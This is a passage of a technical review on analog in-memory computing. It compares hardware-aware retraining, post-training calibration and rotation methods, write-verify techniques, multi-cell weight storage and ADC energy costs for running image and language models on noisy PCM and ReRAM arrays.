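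The IR-drop result matters more, because detailed models of IR drop are closer to real circuits. Evidence suggests that a different training procedure can cope with errors of this type. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* describes a simulator calibrated on the 16 × 16 flash-type array mentioned earlier. In this simulator, row interference and the unsteady column voltage, which both depend on the inputs, together raised the error of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 by 22 points. Retraining used the detailed model in the forward pass and an ideal array in the backward pass. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the network was slightly more accurate than it had been with 5-bit converters alone.

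Fang and Wang's failure may therefore have come partly from the error itself and partly from working backward through a complicated model. The two studies used different circuits and error sizes, so comparing them can't confirm this. The recovery on the flash array was also simulated, and the simulator used the same strength for every column amplifier, although the measured strengths varied.

Luquin and colleagues found that training with random weight noise alone protects networks poorly against IR drop. Training a network to tolerate IR drop probably requires simulating it.

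### One run for all chips, or one run per chip

Rasch, Büchel and their colleagues followed Joshi and colleagues in training a network once for a whole type of chip. A network trained this way cannot learn to correct errors specific to one chip. If a certain column always reads 3% low, training on that chip could teach the network to correct that column, whereas training for the whole type only teaches it to tolerate such errors in any column.

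The alternative is chip-in-the-loop training, also called hardware-in-the-loop training, in which the real chip computes the forward pass and software computes the gradients and weight updates. In the Heidelberg doctoral thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) reports that this compensates well for a particular device's distortions, including unmodelled ones. However, training can run no faster than the chip and needs the chip throughout. To speed up the process, Klein built a detailed software model of BrainScaleS-2.

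Training with the chip in the loop also has to be repeated for every chip, so a thousand chips need a thousand runs, while software training needs only one. Joshi and colleagues say the same problem affects methods that first measure a chip's defects and then train a network around them.

Chip-in-the-loop training can also adapt a network to differences between converters and wires, because these stay the same when the weights change. The network cannot learn to correct programming errors, because they change with every write. A compromise would be to train for the whole chip family in software, write the cells once, and use the real chip only to tune digital parameters such as scales or adapters. A later section describes further problems with training that updates the weights in the memory cells.

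### When the simulated noise is wrong

Simulated noise never matches a chip exactly. The usual training noise has the same size for every weight in a column, but the programming error in IBM's 64-core PCM chip varies with the weight. The error is about 1.4% of the column's largest weight for a weight of zero, 5% for a weight half as large as the maximum and 12% for the maximum itself, according to the formula in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*. The 2 to 3% that Büchel and colleagues used in training is about right for small weights, which are the most common, but too low for large ones.

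Joshi and colleagues found that moderate mismatches between the training noise and the chip's noise do little harm, as a broad range of training noise gave similar accuracy on PCM. Training with somewhat more noise than the chip had gave the same accuracy as an exact match, or about 0.1 points more. Training itself began to suffer when the noise exceeded 8%. They also tried adding the noise elsewhere, such as to the layers' inputs or the training images. Each version could reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 after tuning, but networks trained with noise on the weights kept their accuracy better as the cells aged.

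Larger mismatches between the noise in training and the noise in use reduce accuracy substantially. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, added noise to the signals between layers and tested networks over a thirtyfold range of noise strengths. A network trained at one strength did well near that strength and worse when the noise was weaker or stronger. They compared its accuracy over the whole range with an upper bound, found by training a separate network for each strength. The network trained at one strength reached 72.3% of the bound on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images.

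Their remedy is to vary the noise strength during training, drawing it each time from a bell curve centred near the expected value, so the network trains under both quiet and noisy conditions. This raised the figures to 97.3% and 89.9% with no extra training time. All these tests used simulated, purely random noise, so they give little evidence about what happens when the kind of error changes, such as when a network trained for random noise runs on a chip with severe IR drop.

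Training with too much noise also lowers accuracy when the chip turns out better than expected. In ABNAT's experiments, a transformer trained with plain noise at 0.20 scored only 69.59% when it ran without noise, while the version trained without noise scored 86.28% even at a noise level of 0.05. ABNAT's own version trained at 0.20 scored 79.29% without noise. Training for the worst chip in a batch, or for the end of a long service life, therefore reduces accuracy on the good chips and early in their service.

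## Can a trained network be adapted without retraining it?

In simulation, a trained network can be adapted without retraining. Adjusting the digital settings around the arrays recovers part of the lost accuracy. Storing each layer in a different but mathematically equivalent form recovers much more, and brings image networks and the larger language models within a few points of their floating-point accuracy. Small language models still do better with retraining.

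### Setting the ranges

Every array needs an input range for its DACs, a scale that turns weights into conductances, and an output range for its ADCs. Lammie, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training*, adjust these settings after training. They run sample data through each array and set the DAC range at a chosen percentile of the inputs, which clips a few extreme values but lets the rest use more of the range. They also estimate the largest current each column is likely to carry. If the estimate is 25% above the ADC's limit, they lower that column's largest conductance from 25 to 20 µS and scale the output back up digitally.

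Calibration was tested on RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, using simulated PCM arrays with 8-bit converters. One hour after the weights were written to the arrays, calibration raised the average score on eight language tasks from 76.3 to 81.6, compared with 85.9 for the same weights without noise. The calibrated score was within 0.1 points of the score from learning the ranges during training. However, RoBERTa had already gone through hardware-aware training, so the gain came on top of retraining and doesn't show that calibration can replace it.

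A similar calibration reduces the effect of IR drop. Luquin and colleagues run known inputs through an array, compare the outputs with the exact results, and compute one shift and one scale for each column. These corrections restore the average signal but leave random noise almost unchanged. They made BERT and ALBERT, both already trained with noise, much more resilient to IR drop.

### Rescaling for drift

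To correct the average drift, a chip has to measure how much conductance the array has lost. Joshi and colleagues do this with a group of L columns whose conductances they know from just after writing, at time t₀. Later, while the chip is idle, they apply a fixed voltage V to all the rows and read the current I of each column in the group:

α̂ = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_L) / (V × G_total(t₀))

Here G_total(t₀) is the total conductance of those columns at t₀. During inference, digital logic divides every output by α̂. Suppose the columns had a total conductance of 1,000 µS just after writing. At 0.2 V, they should carry 200 µA. If they carry only 156 µA an hour later, α̂ is 0.78. In a network with batch normalization, this factor merges with an existing scale and adds no work during inference.

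Two errors remain. In Joshi and colleagues' model, read noise makes accuracy fluctuate, while the variation in drift between cells makes it fall steadily.

### Refreshing batch-normalization statistics

A batch-normalization layer subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both recorded during training, then applies a learned scale and shift. As an array ages, its outputs stop matching the stored statistics. AdaBS, a method from Joshi and colleagues, runs calibration images through the aged array to update the mean and standard deviation, and leaves the learned scale and shift unchanged.

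Each batch of images updates the stored mean m to p × m + (1 − p) × m_batch, where m_batch is the mean for that batch. The method sets p = 0.015^(1/n) for n batches, so the original mean always ends up with a weight of pⁿ = 1.5%. For 13 batches of 200 images, p is 0.72.

With weights measured on the PCM chip, AdaBS kept ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 93.5% for a day, 0.9 points better than drift rescaling alone. In simulation, the gain grew to 1.8 points after a year, and to 7 points for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. AdaBS does better because it adjusts each column separately, whereas rescaling used one factor for a whole layer. However, AdaBS requires the system to store calibration images and process them periodically.

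AdaBS works only in networks with batch normalization, which transformers generally lack. Joshi and colleagues tested it on networks they had trained with noise, whereas Karfakis and Gupta tried it on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 6-bit ADCs. When they calibrated the network only once, one second after writing the weights, its accuracy five days later was 7.2% on PCM and 42.7% on ReRAM. Recalibrating on the fifth day helped, but accuracy was still 5.2 points lower on PCM and 13.5 points lower on ReRAM than with their proposed method.

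### The same layer in another form

Karfakis and Gupta change the numbers that the array works with, but not the result that the layer computes. They use the identity

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ) (R_in (x − μ)) + Wμ

where μ is a fixed vector and R_in and R_out are orthogonal matrices. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates a vector (possibly with a reflection) without changing its length, and multiplying by its transpose, marked ᵀ, reverses this. The rotations therefore cancel, leaving W(x − μ) + Wμ, which is Wx.

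The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic but have different errors on a chip. The cells store R_out W R_inᵀ instead of W, the DACs convert R_in(x − μ) instead of x, and the ADCs read a rotated output. Digital logic then adds up the partial sums, reverses the output rotation and adds Wμ, which Karfakis and Gupta compute in advance and merge with the layer's bias.

**Centering** means subtracting μ, the average of each input channel over calibration data. The average input always produces the same output, Wμ, so computing it on the array adds error for no benefit. In a typical layer, the average accounts for 32% of the squared size of the inputs in Qwen3-1.7B and 28% in ResNet-50, but only 8% in ViT-B/16. Centering therefore did little for ViT-B/16. With the rotations already in place, it changed accuracy by at most half a point.

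**Output rotation** spreads large outputs over many columns. A small rotation turns four numbers a, b, c and d into

½(a + b + c − d), ½(a + b − c + d), ½(a − b + c + d), ½(−a + b + c + d)

and applying it twice gives back the original numbers. It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, −4), which has the same length but half the peak. The table shows why this helps a 4-bit ADC, which has seven steps on each side of zero. In both cases, the range fits the largest value.

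| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ADC reading without rotation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated output | 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.75 | −3.75 |
| ADC reading of the rotated output | 4.07 | 4.75 | 4.07 | −4.07 |
| Reading after rotating back | 8.48 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.34 |

Without rotation, the ADC reads the three small outputs as zero. With rotation, they come out at about two thirds of their size, but the large output has an error of 0.48. The total squared error falls from 0.75 to 0.31. Karfakis and Gupta rotate up to 256 outputs at a time. In the layers they measured in ViT-B/16 and Qwen3-1.7B, this cut the ratio of the largest output to the typical one about fourfold.

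**Regular Hadamard matrices** are needed because some errors affect all columns equally. A Hadamard matrix has entries of equal size that differ only in sign, so it spreads a value evenly and needs only additions. The standard version has one all-positive row. If a drifting reference makes every column read 0.5 too high, that row adds up all the errors when the chip rotates the outputs back. In a block of 256, one output is then wrong by 256 × 0.5 / 16 = 8 and the others are exact. In a regular Hadamard matrix, such as the four-number one above, every row and column adds up to 1, so an error of 0.5 on every column stays 0.5 on every output.

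In the simulations, ViT-B/16 scored 82.7% with regular matrices and 0.0% with standard ones five days after its weights were written to ReRAM arrays with a fixed reference and 8-bit ADCs. Both versions worked when a reference column aged along with the weights.

**Input rotation** mainly reduces errors from the cells. The largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, and rotating both inputs and outputs lowers the ratio of the largest weight to the typical one by a factor of 2.5 in ViT-B/16 and 2.9 in Qwen3-1.7B. A typical weight can therefore be stored at a higher conductance. If its target rises from 2.5 to 6.25 µS, the programming error in the PCM model described earlier falls from 18% to 11% of the target. The improvement is less than 2.5-fold because higher conductances have larger absolute errors. They also carry more current, which should increase IR drop.

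The input rotation has to stay within each array. When a layer spans several arrays, an unusually large input affects only the array that holds its row. Rotating the whole input vector spreads that input to every array, and the partial sums could become large numbers that cancel only after the ADCs have rounded them. With 4-bit ADCs, rotating the whole vector raised the ADC error in one type of layer by 24% in Phi-3-mini and by 62% in Llama-3.2-1B. A rotation within a single array cancels before the current reaches the ADC, so the partial sums do not change.

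### What the transformation recovers

Karfakis and Gupta simulated 512 × 512 arrays with 8-bit DACs, giving each array one weight scale and one ADC range. On ReRAM with 6-bit ADCs, one day after writing, ViT-B/16 scored 82.9% and Phi-4 scored 72.2%. Both scores are within 2.2 points of floating point, whereas the unmodified networks lost more than 45 points. All the image networks came within 4.2 points of floating point with 6- or 8-bit ADCs, and 4-bit ADCs lowered scores by another 2.3 points on average.

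Language models needed one more change because the extreme first token described earlier stretches the DAC range. Karfakis and Gupta compute that token digitally once and store the result for reuse. For Qwen3-1.7B, this cut perplexity from about 229 to 22. The table shows language-model accuracy in the hardest converter setting, with 4-bit ADCs on ReRAM after one day. The last column is normalized accuracy, assuming guessing scores 25%.

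| Model | Floating point | Unmodified | Centered and rotated | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1% | 24.2% | 42.0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.0% | 23.7% | 48.2% | 68% |
| Phi-3-mini | 68.4% | 24.9% | 61.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 24.4% | 63.1% | 83% |
| Phi-4 | 74.4% | 31.5% | 70.9% | 93% |

The two smallest models lose almost a third of their advantage over guessing, and Phi-4 loses only 7%.

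The transformed networks also degrade more slowly over time. Karfakis and Gupta wrote and calibrated the arrays once, then read them up to five days later with 6-bit ADCs, adjusting only the drift factor on PCM. Qwen3-1.7B lost more than the image networks, which lost at most 1.7 points, so a chip would need to rewrite its cells less often.

The method adds less than 1% to the number of operations. A rotation in blocks of 256 takes seven additions per number, so for a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, rotating and centering take about 27,600 additions and subtractions, or 0.6% of the 4.7 million operations in the matrix product. But this percentage understates the overhead, because the array does the matrix product efficiently while digital circuits do the additions. Digital work can already be the bottleneck on analog chips, and Karfakis and Gupta have not yet measured the effect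 on a whole system. A designer can reduce the overhead by using smaller blocks or skipping some rotations, since the output rotations alone provide most of the gain.

### Why methods for digital chips can fail

Rounding a network to 8 or 4 bits for a digital chip raises similar problems, and engineers have several ways to do it without retraining. Some of these methods make the problems worse on an analog array.

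One family of methods shrinks large inputs and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. Suppose an array's largest weight is 1 and one input channel is eight times larger than the rest. Dividing that input by 8 and multiplying its weights by 8 leaves the result unchanged, but a weight of 0.5 in that channel becomes 4, which is now the largest in the array. The largest weight is stored at 25 µS, so the conductance for the weight of 1 drops from 25 µS to 6.25 µS, and the same cell error distorts it more. Karfakis and Gupta found that two methods of this kind, OS+ and RepQ-ViT, collapsed in most settings.

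Rotation can also fail. QuaRot, a rotation method for digital chips, uses standard Hadamard matrices with random signs and does not center the inputs or account for the boundaries between arrays. On PCM with 4-bit ADCs, Phi-4 scored 25.6% with QuaRot, 58.1% with no treatment and 69.4% with the analog version. Büchel and colleagues had a similar result with SpinQuant, which learns its rotations. Phi-3-mini scored 30.1% with SpinQuant on noisy 4-bit weights with fixed input ranges, compared with 82.1% in floating point.

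NORA, a 2025 method for language models, also moves magnitude between inputs and weights, but chooses how much to move based on analog noise. According to Karfakis and Gupta, it does not address drift. It also needs separate settings for every column and a DAC range that changes with the input. Their method, with one setting per array and a fixed DAC range, came within 1.6 points of NORA. With per-column settings, it did better than NORA.

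### Changing the hardware instead

*RAELLA* (Andrulis, Emer and Sze, 2023) also avoids retraining, but it redesigns the array. Its ReRAM design splits each 8-bit weight across several cells and reads the columns with a 7-bit ADC that covers −64 to 63 in steps of one, so the column sums must stay small.

RAELLA keeps the analog sums small by storing each weight as its difference from a center value. Take four weights of 100, 104, 96 and 101, and let every input be 1. The sum is 401, far outside the ADC's range. With a center of 100, the array stores 0, 4, −4 and 1 and returns a sum of 1, and digital logic then adds 100 times the sum of the inputs. RAELLA also sends several bits of each input at once. The ADC saturates for about 2% of the sums, and RAELLA repeats those calculations one input bit at a time.

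ADC saturation in RAELLA lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points across seven networks. When the center was set to zero, as in the usual pairs of positive and negative cells, ShuffleNetV2 lost 16.36 points. For the image networks, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses, an easier test than the one Karfakis and Gupta used. RAELLA needs extra cells and time, with eleven passes through the array for each input, but it used about a quarter of the energy of ISAAC, an earlier design that also works without retraining.

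### Is retraining still worth it?

Karfakis and Gupta compared their method with the published results of hardware-aware training, after rebuilding the original simulations as closely as they could. All the results use 8-bit converters. The ResNet results are for one day after the weights were written, with a separate weight scale for each column.

| Network and cells | Floating point | Unmodified | Retrained | Centered and rotated |
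|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PCM | 76.1% | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18, PCM | 69.5% | 56.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, ReRAM | 76.1% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-18, ReRAM | 69.5% | 44.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Phi-3-mini, PCM | 82.3% | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PCM | 49.4% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

The two approaches differ by at most one point on the ResNets. However, Karfakis and Gupta also fitted these networks' digital scales and batch-normalization parameters to the simulated chip, so only the analog weights were not retrained.

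The language-model comparison depends on the noise level. The rebuilt simulation was milder than Büchel and colleagues' original, so Karfakis and Gupta raised the programming noise by 10% to make models with noise alone score about the same in both. Without this adjustment, their method would have scored 79.3% on Phi-3-mini and 44.5% on Llama-3.2-1B, close to the retrained versions. With it, the method recovers about half of what Llama-3.2-1B lost, while retraining recovers about two thirds.

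Retraining a language model takes up to 20 billion tokens, while Karfakis and Gupta's calibration takes about 8,000 per task. Retraining is hard to justify for a large model, because the transformation leaves a small gap and a training run is very expensive. A small language model is cheaper to retrain and has more to gain.

It may be possible to combine the two approaches, for example by starting hardware-aware training from the transformed weights, but Karfakis and Gupta compared them only as alternatives. Lammie and colleagues found that optimizing ranges after training gained 0.9 points even when the network had already learned them during training, so at least the simpler corrections add to what retraining achieves.

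## Can the weights be written more accurately, and what does that cost?

Checking and correcting each cell during writing cuts the typical error about threefold, and better cells or several cells per weight can cut it further. Some of these remedies use extra energy only when the chip writes the weights, so they add little to the energy used per answer. Others, such as extra columns and finer converters, use extra energy on every input, which can cancel much of what analog computing saves.

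### The write-verify loop

In write-verify, the controller applies pulses to raise or lower a cell's conductance until a reading falls within an accepted margin of the target. Here is an invented run for the 12.5 µS cell, with a margin of 0.25 µS.

| Round | True conductance | Reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 µS | 11.1 µS | raise |
| 2 | 12.0 µS | 11.9 µS | raise |
| 3 | 12.5 µS | 12.1 µS | raise |
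| 4 | 12.9 µS | 12.7 µS | stop |

In round 3 the cell was exactly right, but a low reading made the controller adjust it. In round 4 another low reading made the controller accept a cell that was 0.4 µS too high. Read noise therefore sets a minimum error, and narrowing the margin doesn't reduce it but only makes the controller reject more good cells.

Waiting between pulses helps with cells that are unstable just after a write. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues assume that the controller pulses each row once and moves on through the array before coming back. The loop still cannot prevent changes after the last check. Falcone and colleagues' ReRAM cells, for example, lost most of their initial precision to relaxation within ten minutes.

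Write-verify is slow. *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) simulated cells whose error had a standard deviation of 0.1 in normalized units after a single write. Write-verify reduced this to 0.03 but took an average of ten write cycles per weight. The paper cites an estimate that programming ResNet-18's 11 million weights can take more than a week. At that rate, about 54 milliseconds per weight, a model with a billion weights would take more than a year and a half, though arrays that write in parallel would be faster.

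### Reading the cells in combinations

If read noise is the limit, the obvious remedy is to read each cell several times and average. *HARP* gets a similar benefit without extra reads. An ordinary check of four cells with conductances a, b, c and d takes four readings, one for each cell. HARP also takes four, but each one covers all the cells, with the voltage reversed on some rows to give a minus sign:

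y₁ = a + b + c + d
y₂ = a − b + c − d
y₃ = a + b − c − d
y₄ = a − b − c + d

The signs form a Hadamard matrix, so adding and subtracting the readings recovers each cell's value. For example, b = (y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄) / 4. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in b is σ√4 / 4 = σ/2, half that of a direct reading. With 32 cells in a column, the noise falls by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

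The combinations also remove most of an offset that affects every reading equally, such as an error in the column's ADC. The offset cancels in the sum for b because it is added twice and subtracted twice. Only cell a keeps the full offset, which is no larger than in an ordinary reading, whereas in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations one network output collected a whole block's error.

Write-verify only has to determine whether a cell's value is too high, too low or close enough, so HARP skips the full analog-to-digital conversion and makes one or two comparisons with the expected value. This saves a lot of time and energy, because the analog-to-digital converter accounts for over 70% of the time and over 90% of the energy of write-verify in HARP's simulations.

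The simulations used 32 × 32 ReRAM arrays and set the read noise at 0.7 of an ADC step, close to the 0.73 measured on a real chip. The margin was half a step, so even a perfectly written cell fails 47% of its checks. The table compares ordinary checks with Hadamard readings, first with full conversions and then with comparisons only.

| Method | Rounds | Remaining error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | 28.9 | 4.76 |
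| Hadamard, full conversion | 9.0 | 1.30 |
| Hadamard, comparisons only | 18.9 | 2.20 |

On CIFAR-10 under severe noise, the ordinary method lost more than 20 points of accuracy, while the Hadamard methods lost about 1 point or less. Averaging five ordinary reads also restored the accuracy, but took 9.5 times as much energy as the comparison-only method. When read noise is below about a tenth of a step, the ordinary method does as well as the Hadamard methods and needs no decoding.

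### Verifying only the weights that matter

Most errors in a network's weights barely affect its answers. SWIM finds the few that do and verifies those. After training, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so a small error δᵢ in weight i changes the loss mainly through the second-order term of a Taylor expansion:

change in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢ δᵢ²

Here hᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, the same curvature that training with noise reduces. The formula ignores interactions between weights. Suppose one weight has h = 20 and another has h = 0.5. An error of 0.1 in each adds 0.1 and 0.0025 to the loss, respectively. Reducing the error to 0.03 takes ten write cycles for either weight, but it lowers the loss by 0.091 for the first and 0.0023 for the second.

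One forward and one backward pass give all the second derivatives, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The controller writes every weight once without checking, ranks the weights by second derivative, and verifies the top 5%. It then measures the network's accuracy and continues down the list until the accuracy is high enough.

In LeNet, a small digit classifier, the accuracy lost when a weight was disturbed had a correlation of 0.83 with the second derivative and almost none with the weight's size. SWIM uses the second derivative to choose which weights to verify. With write errors of 0.2, twice the usual level, LeNet scored 94.46% with no verification and 98.58% with full verification. With a tenth of the write cycles, it scored 98.12% when SWIM chose the weights and 96.20% when the largest weights were verified first. Using a tenth of the cycles reduced accuracy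 more on harder tasks. ResNet-18 was within 0.5 points of full verification on CIFAR-10 but up to 3 points below it on Tiny ImageNet.

The tenfold saving assumes that a controller verifies weights one at a time. *HARP* updates a whole column at once, so the slowest cell sets the time. Skipping the easy cells would save energy but not necessarily much time. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of SWIM that works through groups such as rows, and presents it as a way to save time and to protect against rare, severe failures. The original SWIM assumes the same error for every cell, whatever its conductance, which does not fit PCM. *U-SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2024) extends the method to cells with uneven variation.

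Sobol' indices rank weights without derivatives. A weight's index is the share of the variation in a network's output that comes from that weight's error alone. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, simulate many chips with random programming errors and sort them into 50 groups by the value that one weight received. If the output varies as much within the groups as across all the chips, that weight hardly matters. They repeat the sorting for every weight, using the same simulated chips.

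It took 50,000 simulated chips to find 209 weights with a measurable effect in a satellite-image network with 10,696 weights. For ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, 750,000 simulations identified 1,205 of 174,128 weights, 768 of them in a single layer near the input.

Portone and colleagues have not yet written the selected weights more accurately and measured the gain, but there is reason to expect a modest one for ResNet-14. Programming errors lowered its average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%, and the indices reflect differences between chips, not that average loss. If errors in a thousand weights each lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on every chip, they would together lower it by 20 points, yet none of those weights would have a high index. The selected weights also explained only about 28% of the variation between chips.

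### Keeping a sensitive layer digital

When the sensitive weights are in the same layer, a designer can compute that layer digitally. Rasch and colleagues' tests also supported this approach, since the layers that needed protection in ResNet-50 held only 2% of its parameters.

Moving the sensitive layer to digital hardware uses more energy than its share of the parameters suggests. In a standard network with ResNet-14's weight count, the layer has 2,304 weights, or 1.3% of the total, but it applies each one at 1,024 positions in the image, so it does about 9% of the network's multiplications. If the analog arrays used a tenth of the energy of digital arithmetic, moving this one layer would raise the network's total energy use by about 80%.

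### Several cells for one weight

If n cells hold the same value with independent errors of size σ, their variances add, so the sum has an error of σ√n and the average has an error of σ/√n. *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017) confirmed this 1/√n scaling on a chip with a million PCM cells. Halving the error, which adds one bit of precision, therefore takes four times as many cells.

Using more cells does not reduce an error that they all share. If every cell also has the same error c, the total error is √(σ²/n + c²). The table uses σ = 0.95 µS, the programming error of the 12.5 µS cell, and an assumed shared error of c = 0.3 µS.

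| Cells per weight | Independent errors only | With a shared error of 0.3 µS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 µS | 1.00 µS |
| 4 | 0.48 µS | 0.56 µS |
| 16 | 0.24 µS | 0.38 µS |
| 64 | 0.12 µS | 0.32 µS |

Temperature changes and average drift are shared errors, so averaging does not remove them. Whether an error is shared also depends on what the chip averages. Averaging several cells that store the same weight reduces programming errors, but averaging repeated reads of one cell does not, because each read contains the same programming error. Averaging repeated reads does not reduce an ADC offset either, and averaging cells reduces it only if their columns have different ADCs.

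Bit slicing is another way to use several cells per weight. An 8-bit weight can be split across two 4-bit cells, with the upper cell's output multiplied by 16. This multiplies the number of distinct values, but if each cell's error is the same fraction of its range, it hardly reduces the error, because the upper cell's error is also multiplied by 16.

| Arrangement | Error as a fraction of the weight's range |
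|---|---|
| One cell | 1.00 r |
| Two slices of 4 bits | 0.94 r |
| Two equal cells | 0.71 r |
| Four slices of 2 bits | 0.78 r |
| Four equal cells | 0.50 r |

Many accelerator designs rely on slicing to tolerate imprecise cells, but *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) points out that designers had not thoroughly tested its effect on the accuracy of whole networks. Slicing still makes sense for cells with only a few states, such as magnetic cells and SRAM.

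Mackin, Rasch and colleagues (2022), in *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks*, searched for the best way to divide a weight over four PCM cells:

W = F × (G⁺ − G⁻) + g⁺ − g⁻

The factor F makes one pair count more than the other. Mackin and colleagues optimized the split for six sizes of weight and interpolated between them, which left 26 numbers to choose instead of the roughly 212 million needed to search over every weight of BERT. Their search minimized the average weight error over time, including drift, and did not require running the network.

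The best F was 2 for all three networks tested. The search filled the low-value pair first, rather than following the intuitive plan of putting most of the weight in the high-value pair and using the other pair for fine adjustment. It did so because an F of 2 doubles any error in the high-value pair. In the PCM model described earlier, a cell at 10 µS has a programming error of 0.86 µS. Storing the same value as 5 µS in the high-value pair gives an error of 0.61 µS, which becomes 1.22 µS after doubling.

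The optimized plan reduced weight errors by 39% just after writing and by 17% after a month, compared with the intuitive plan. The gain shrinks because no way of dividing a weight removes the random part of drift. In simulation, optimized writing and hardware-aware training together brought an LSTM, ResNet-32 and BERT close to their floating-point accuracy. The search must run again for each new network or type of cell, but not for each chip.

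The table above, where equal cells do best, includes only errors in the cells. A larger F also widens the range of weights, and stronger signals suffer less from fixed noise elsewhere, which probably explains why the search chose F = 2 instead of equal cells. *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix-Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators* (2026) similarly notes that equal cells did best in an earlier model because that model included only cell noise and treated ADC rounding separately. The paper replaces Mackin and colleagues' search with a formula.

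A second cell can also store the error of the first, as the review *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* describes. The controller writes the first cells of a column, measures their errors and divides the largest one by the cells' full conductance range to get a scale α. If the largest error is 2 µS and the range is 25 µS, α is 0.08. When a first cell is 1 µS too high, the controller sets its second cell to 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 µS, and the circuit subtracts 0.08 times the second cell's current. This scaling also reduces the second cell's own error of 0.95 µS to about 0.08 µS.

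This twelvefold improvement takes one extra cell, whereas averaging would need about 150. It lasts only while the first cell's conductance stays stable. The same PCM cell has read noise of 0.82 µS after an hour, which the extra cell cannot correct, so the method suits more stable cells better.

### Better cells

The PCM cell from Syed and colleagues produces less read noise because most of the read current flows through a carbon layer, called a projection liner, which does not drift. The lower noise let them write the cells to within 1 or 2% of the target.

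A 10 × 8 array reached more than 5 bits of effective precision for complete matrix-vector products, compared with 3 to 4 bits for typical analog hardware. Averaging reduces error only with the square root of the number of cells, so it would take 4 times as many ordinary cells to gain one bit and 16 times as many to gain two. Drift coefficients were up to 20 times lower than in a conventional cell of the same material. The current needed to start changing a cell's state fell from about 500 to 90 microamperes, and to 50 in a second version. The lower current allows a smaller transistor beside each cell. Accuracy was lowest in intermediate states near the fully crystalline end.

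The array was too small to show much IR drop, and a factory would have to keep films about 5 nanometres thick uniform across a whole wafer.

Xiao and colleagues adapt the network to their magnetic cells without changing the cells. They measure each cell's nearly permanent deviation once in every state and store it with 3-bit precision in a lookup table. Software then picks the state whose actual conductance is closest to each trained weight and fine-tunes the network for a few passes using the measured values. No training happens on the chip, so its cells don't have to be rewritten repeatedly.

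On measured arrays, this cut the error of a 256-input sum from 2.48 to 0.57 steps. In a simulation with 20% variation between cells, a CIFAR-10 network kept 88.38% accuracy, 3.45 points below its baseline, while a network trained with random variation reached 52.99%. But every chip needs its own measurement and fine-tuning.

Ezzadeen, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of binarized neural networks immune to device variation and voltage drop*, describe a design that needs far less precision from each cell. It stores a weight of +1 or −1 in two ReRAM cells in series, one with high resistance and one with low. The voltage between the cells gives the product of the weight and the input, and it is wrong only if the two resistances come close together or swap order. On a test chip with 23 inputs, they measured no errors once the programming current reached 110 microamperes and the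 read voltage exceeded 0.3 volts. The design uses two cells for each bit, and the network has to work with binary weights.

### What precision costs in the converter

More accurate weights are useful only if the ADC can resolve the difference, and finer ADCs use more energy. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) estimates the energy of one conversion with B bits at a supply voltage V as

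E = (100 fJ × B + 0.001 fJ × 4ᴮ) × V²

At 1 volt, this gives:

| ADC bits | Energy per conversion |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 pJ |
| 6 | 0.60 pJ |
| 8 | 0.87 pJ |
| 10 | 2.05 pJ |
| 12 | 17.98 pJ |

Up to about 8 bits, an extra bit of ADC resolution takes little additional energy. Beyond about 10 bits, thermal noise becomes the limit and each extra bit nearly quadruples the energy. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) also puts the change at about 10 bits. Area grows more slowly than energy. In the model from *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024), an ADC that uses ten times as much energy takes up twice the area.

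The number of conversions often matters more than their precision. According to *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022), an array with 128 rows, 2-bit cells and 1-bit inputs already needs an 8-bit ADC. In that design, 8-bit weights take four slices and 8-bit inputs take eight passes, so each output needs 32 conversions. By the formula above, these conversions use 0.22 pJ per multiplication, compared with 0.007 pJ if one conversion were enough. The 32-bit floating-point operation mentioned earlier takes 1.31 pJ, and 8-bit digital arithmetic takes much less.

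*PANTHER* (2019) recommends using more slices with fewer bits each for matrix products, because energy grows linearly with the number of slices but faster than linearly with ADC precision. By the 2023 formula, this saves energy only when the ADCs would otherwise need about 10 bits or more. Below that, the extra conversions use more energy than the lower-precision ADCs save.

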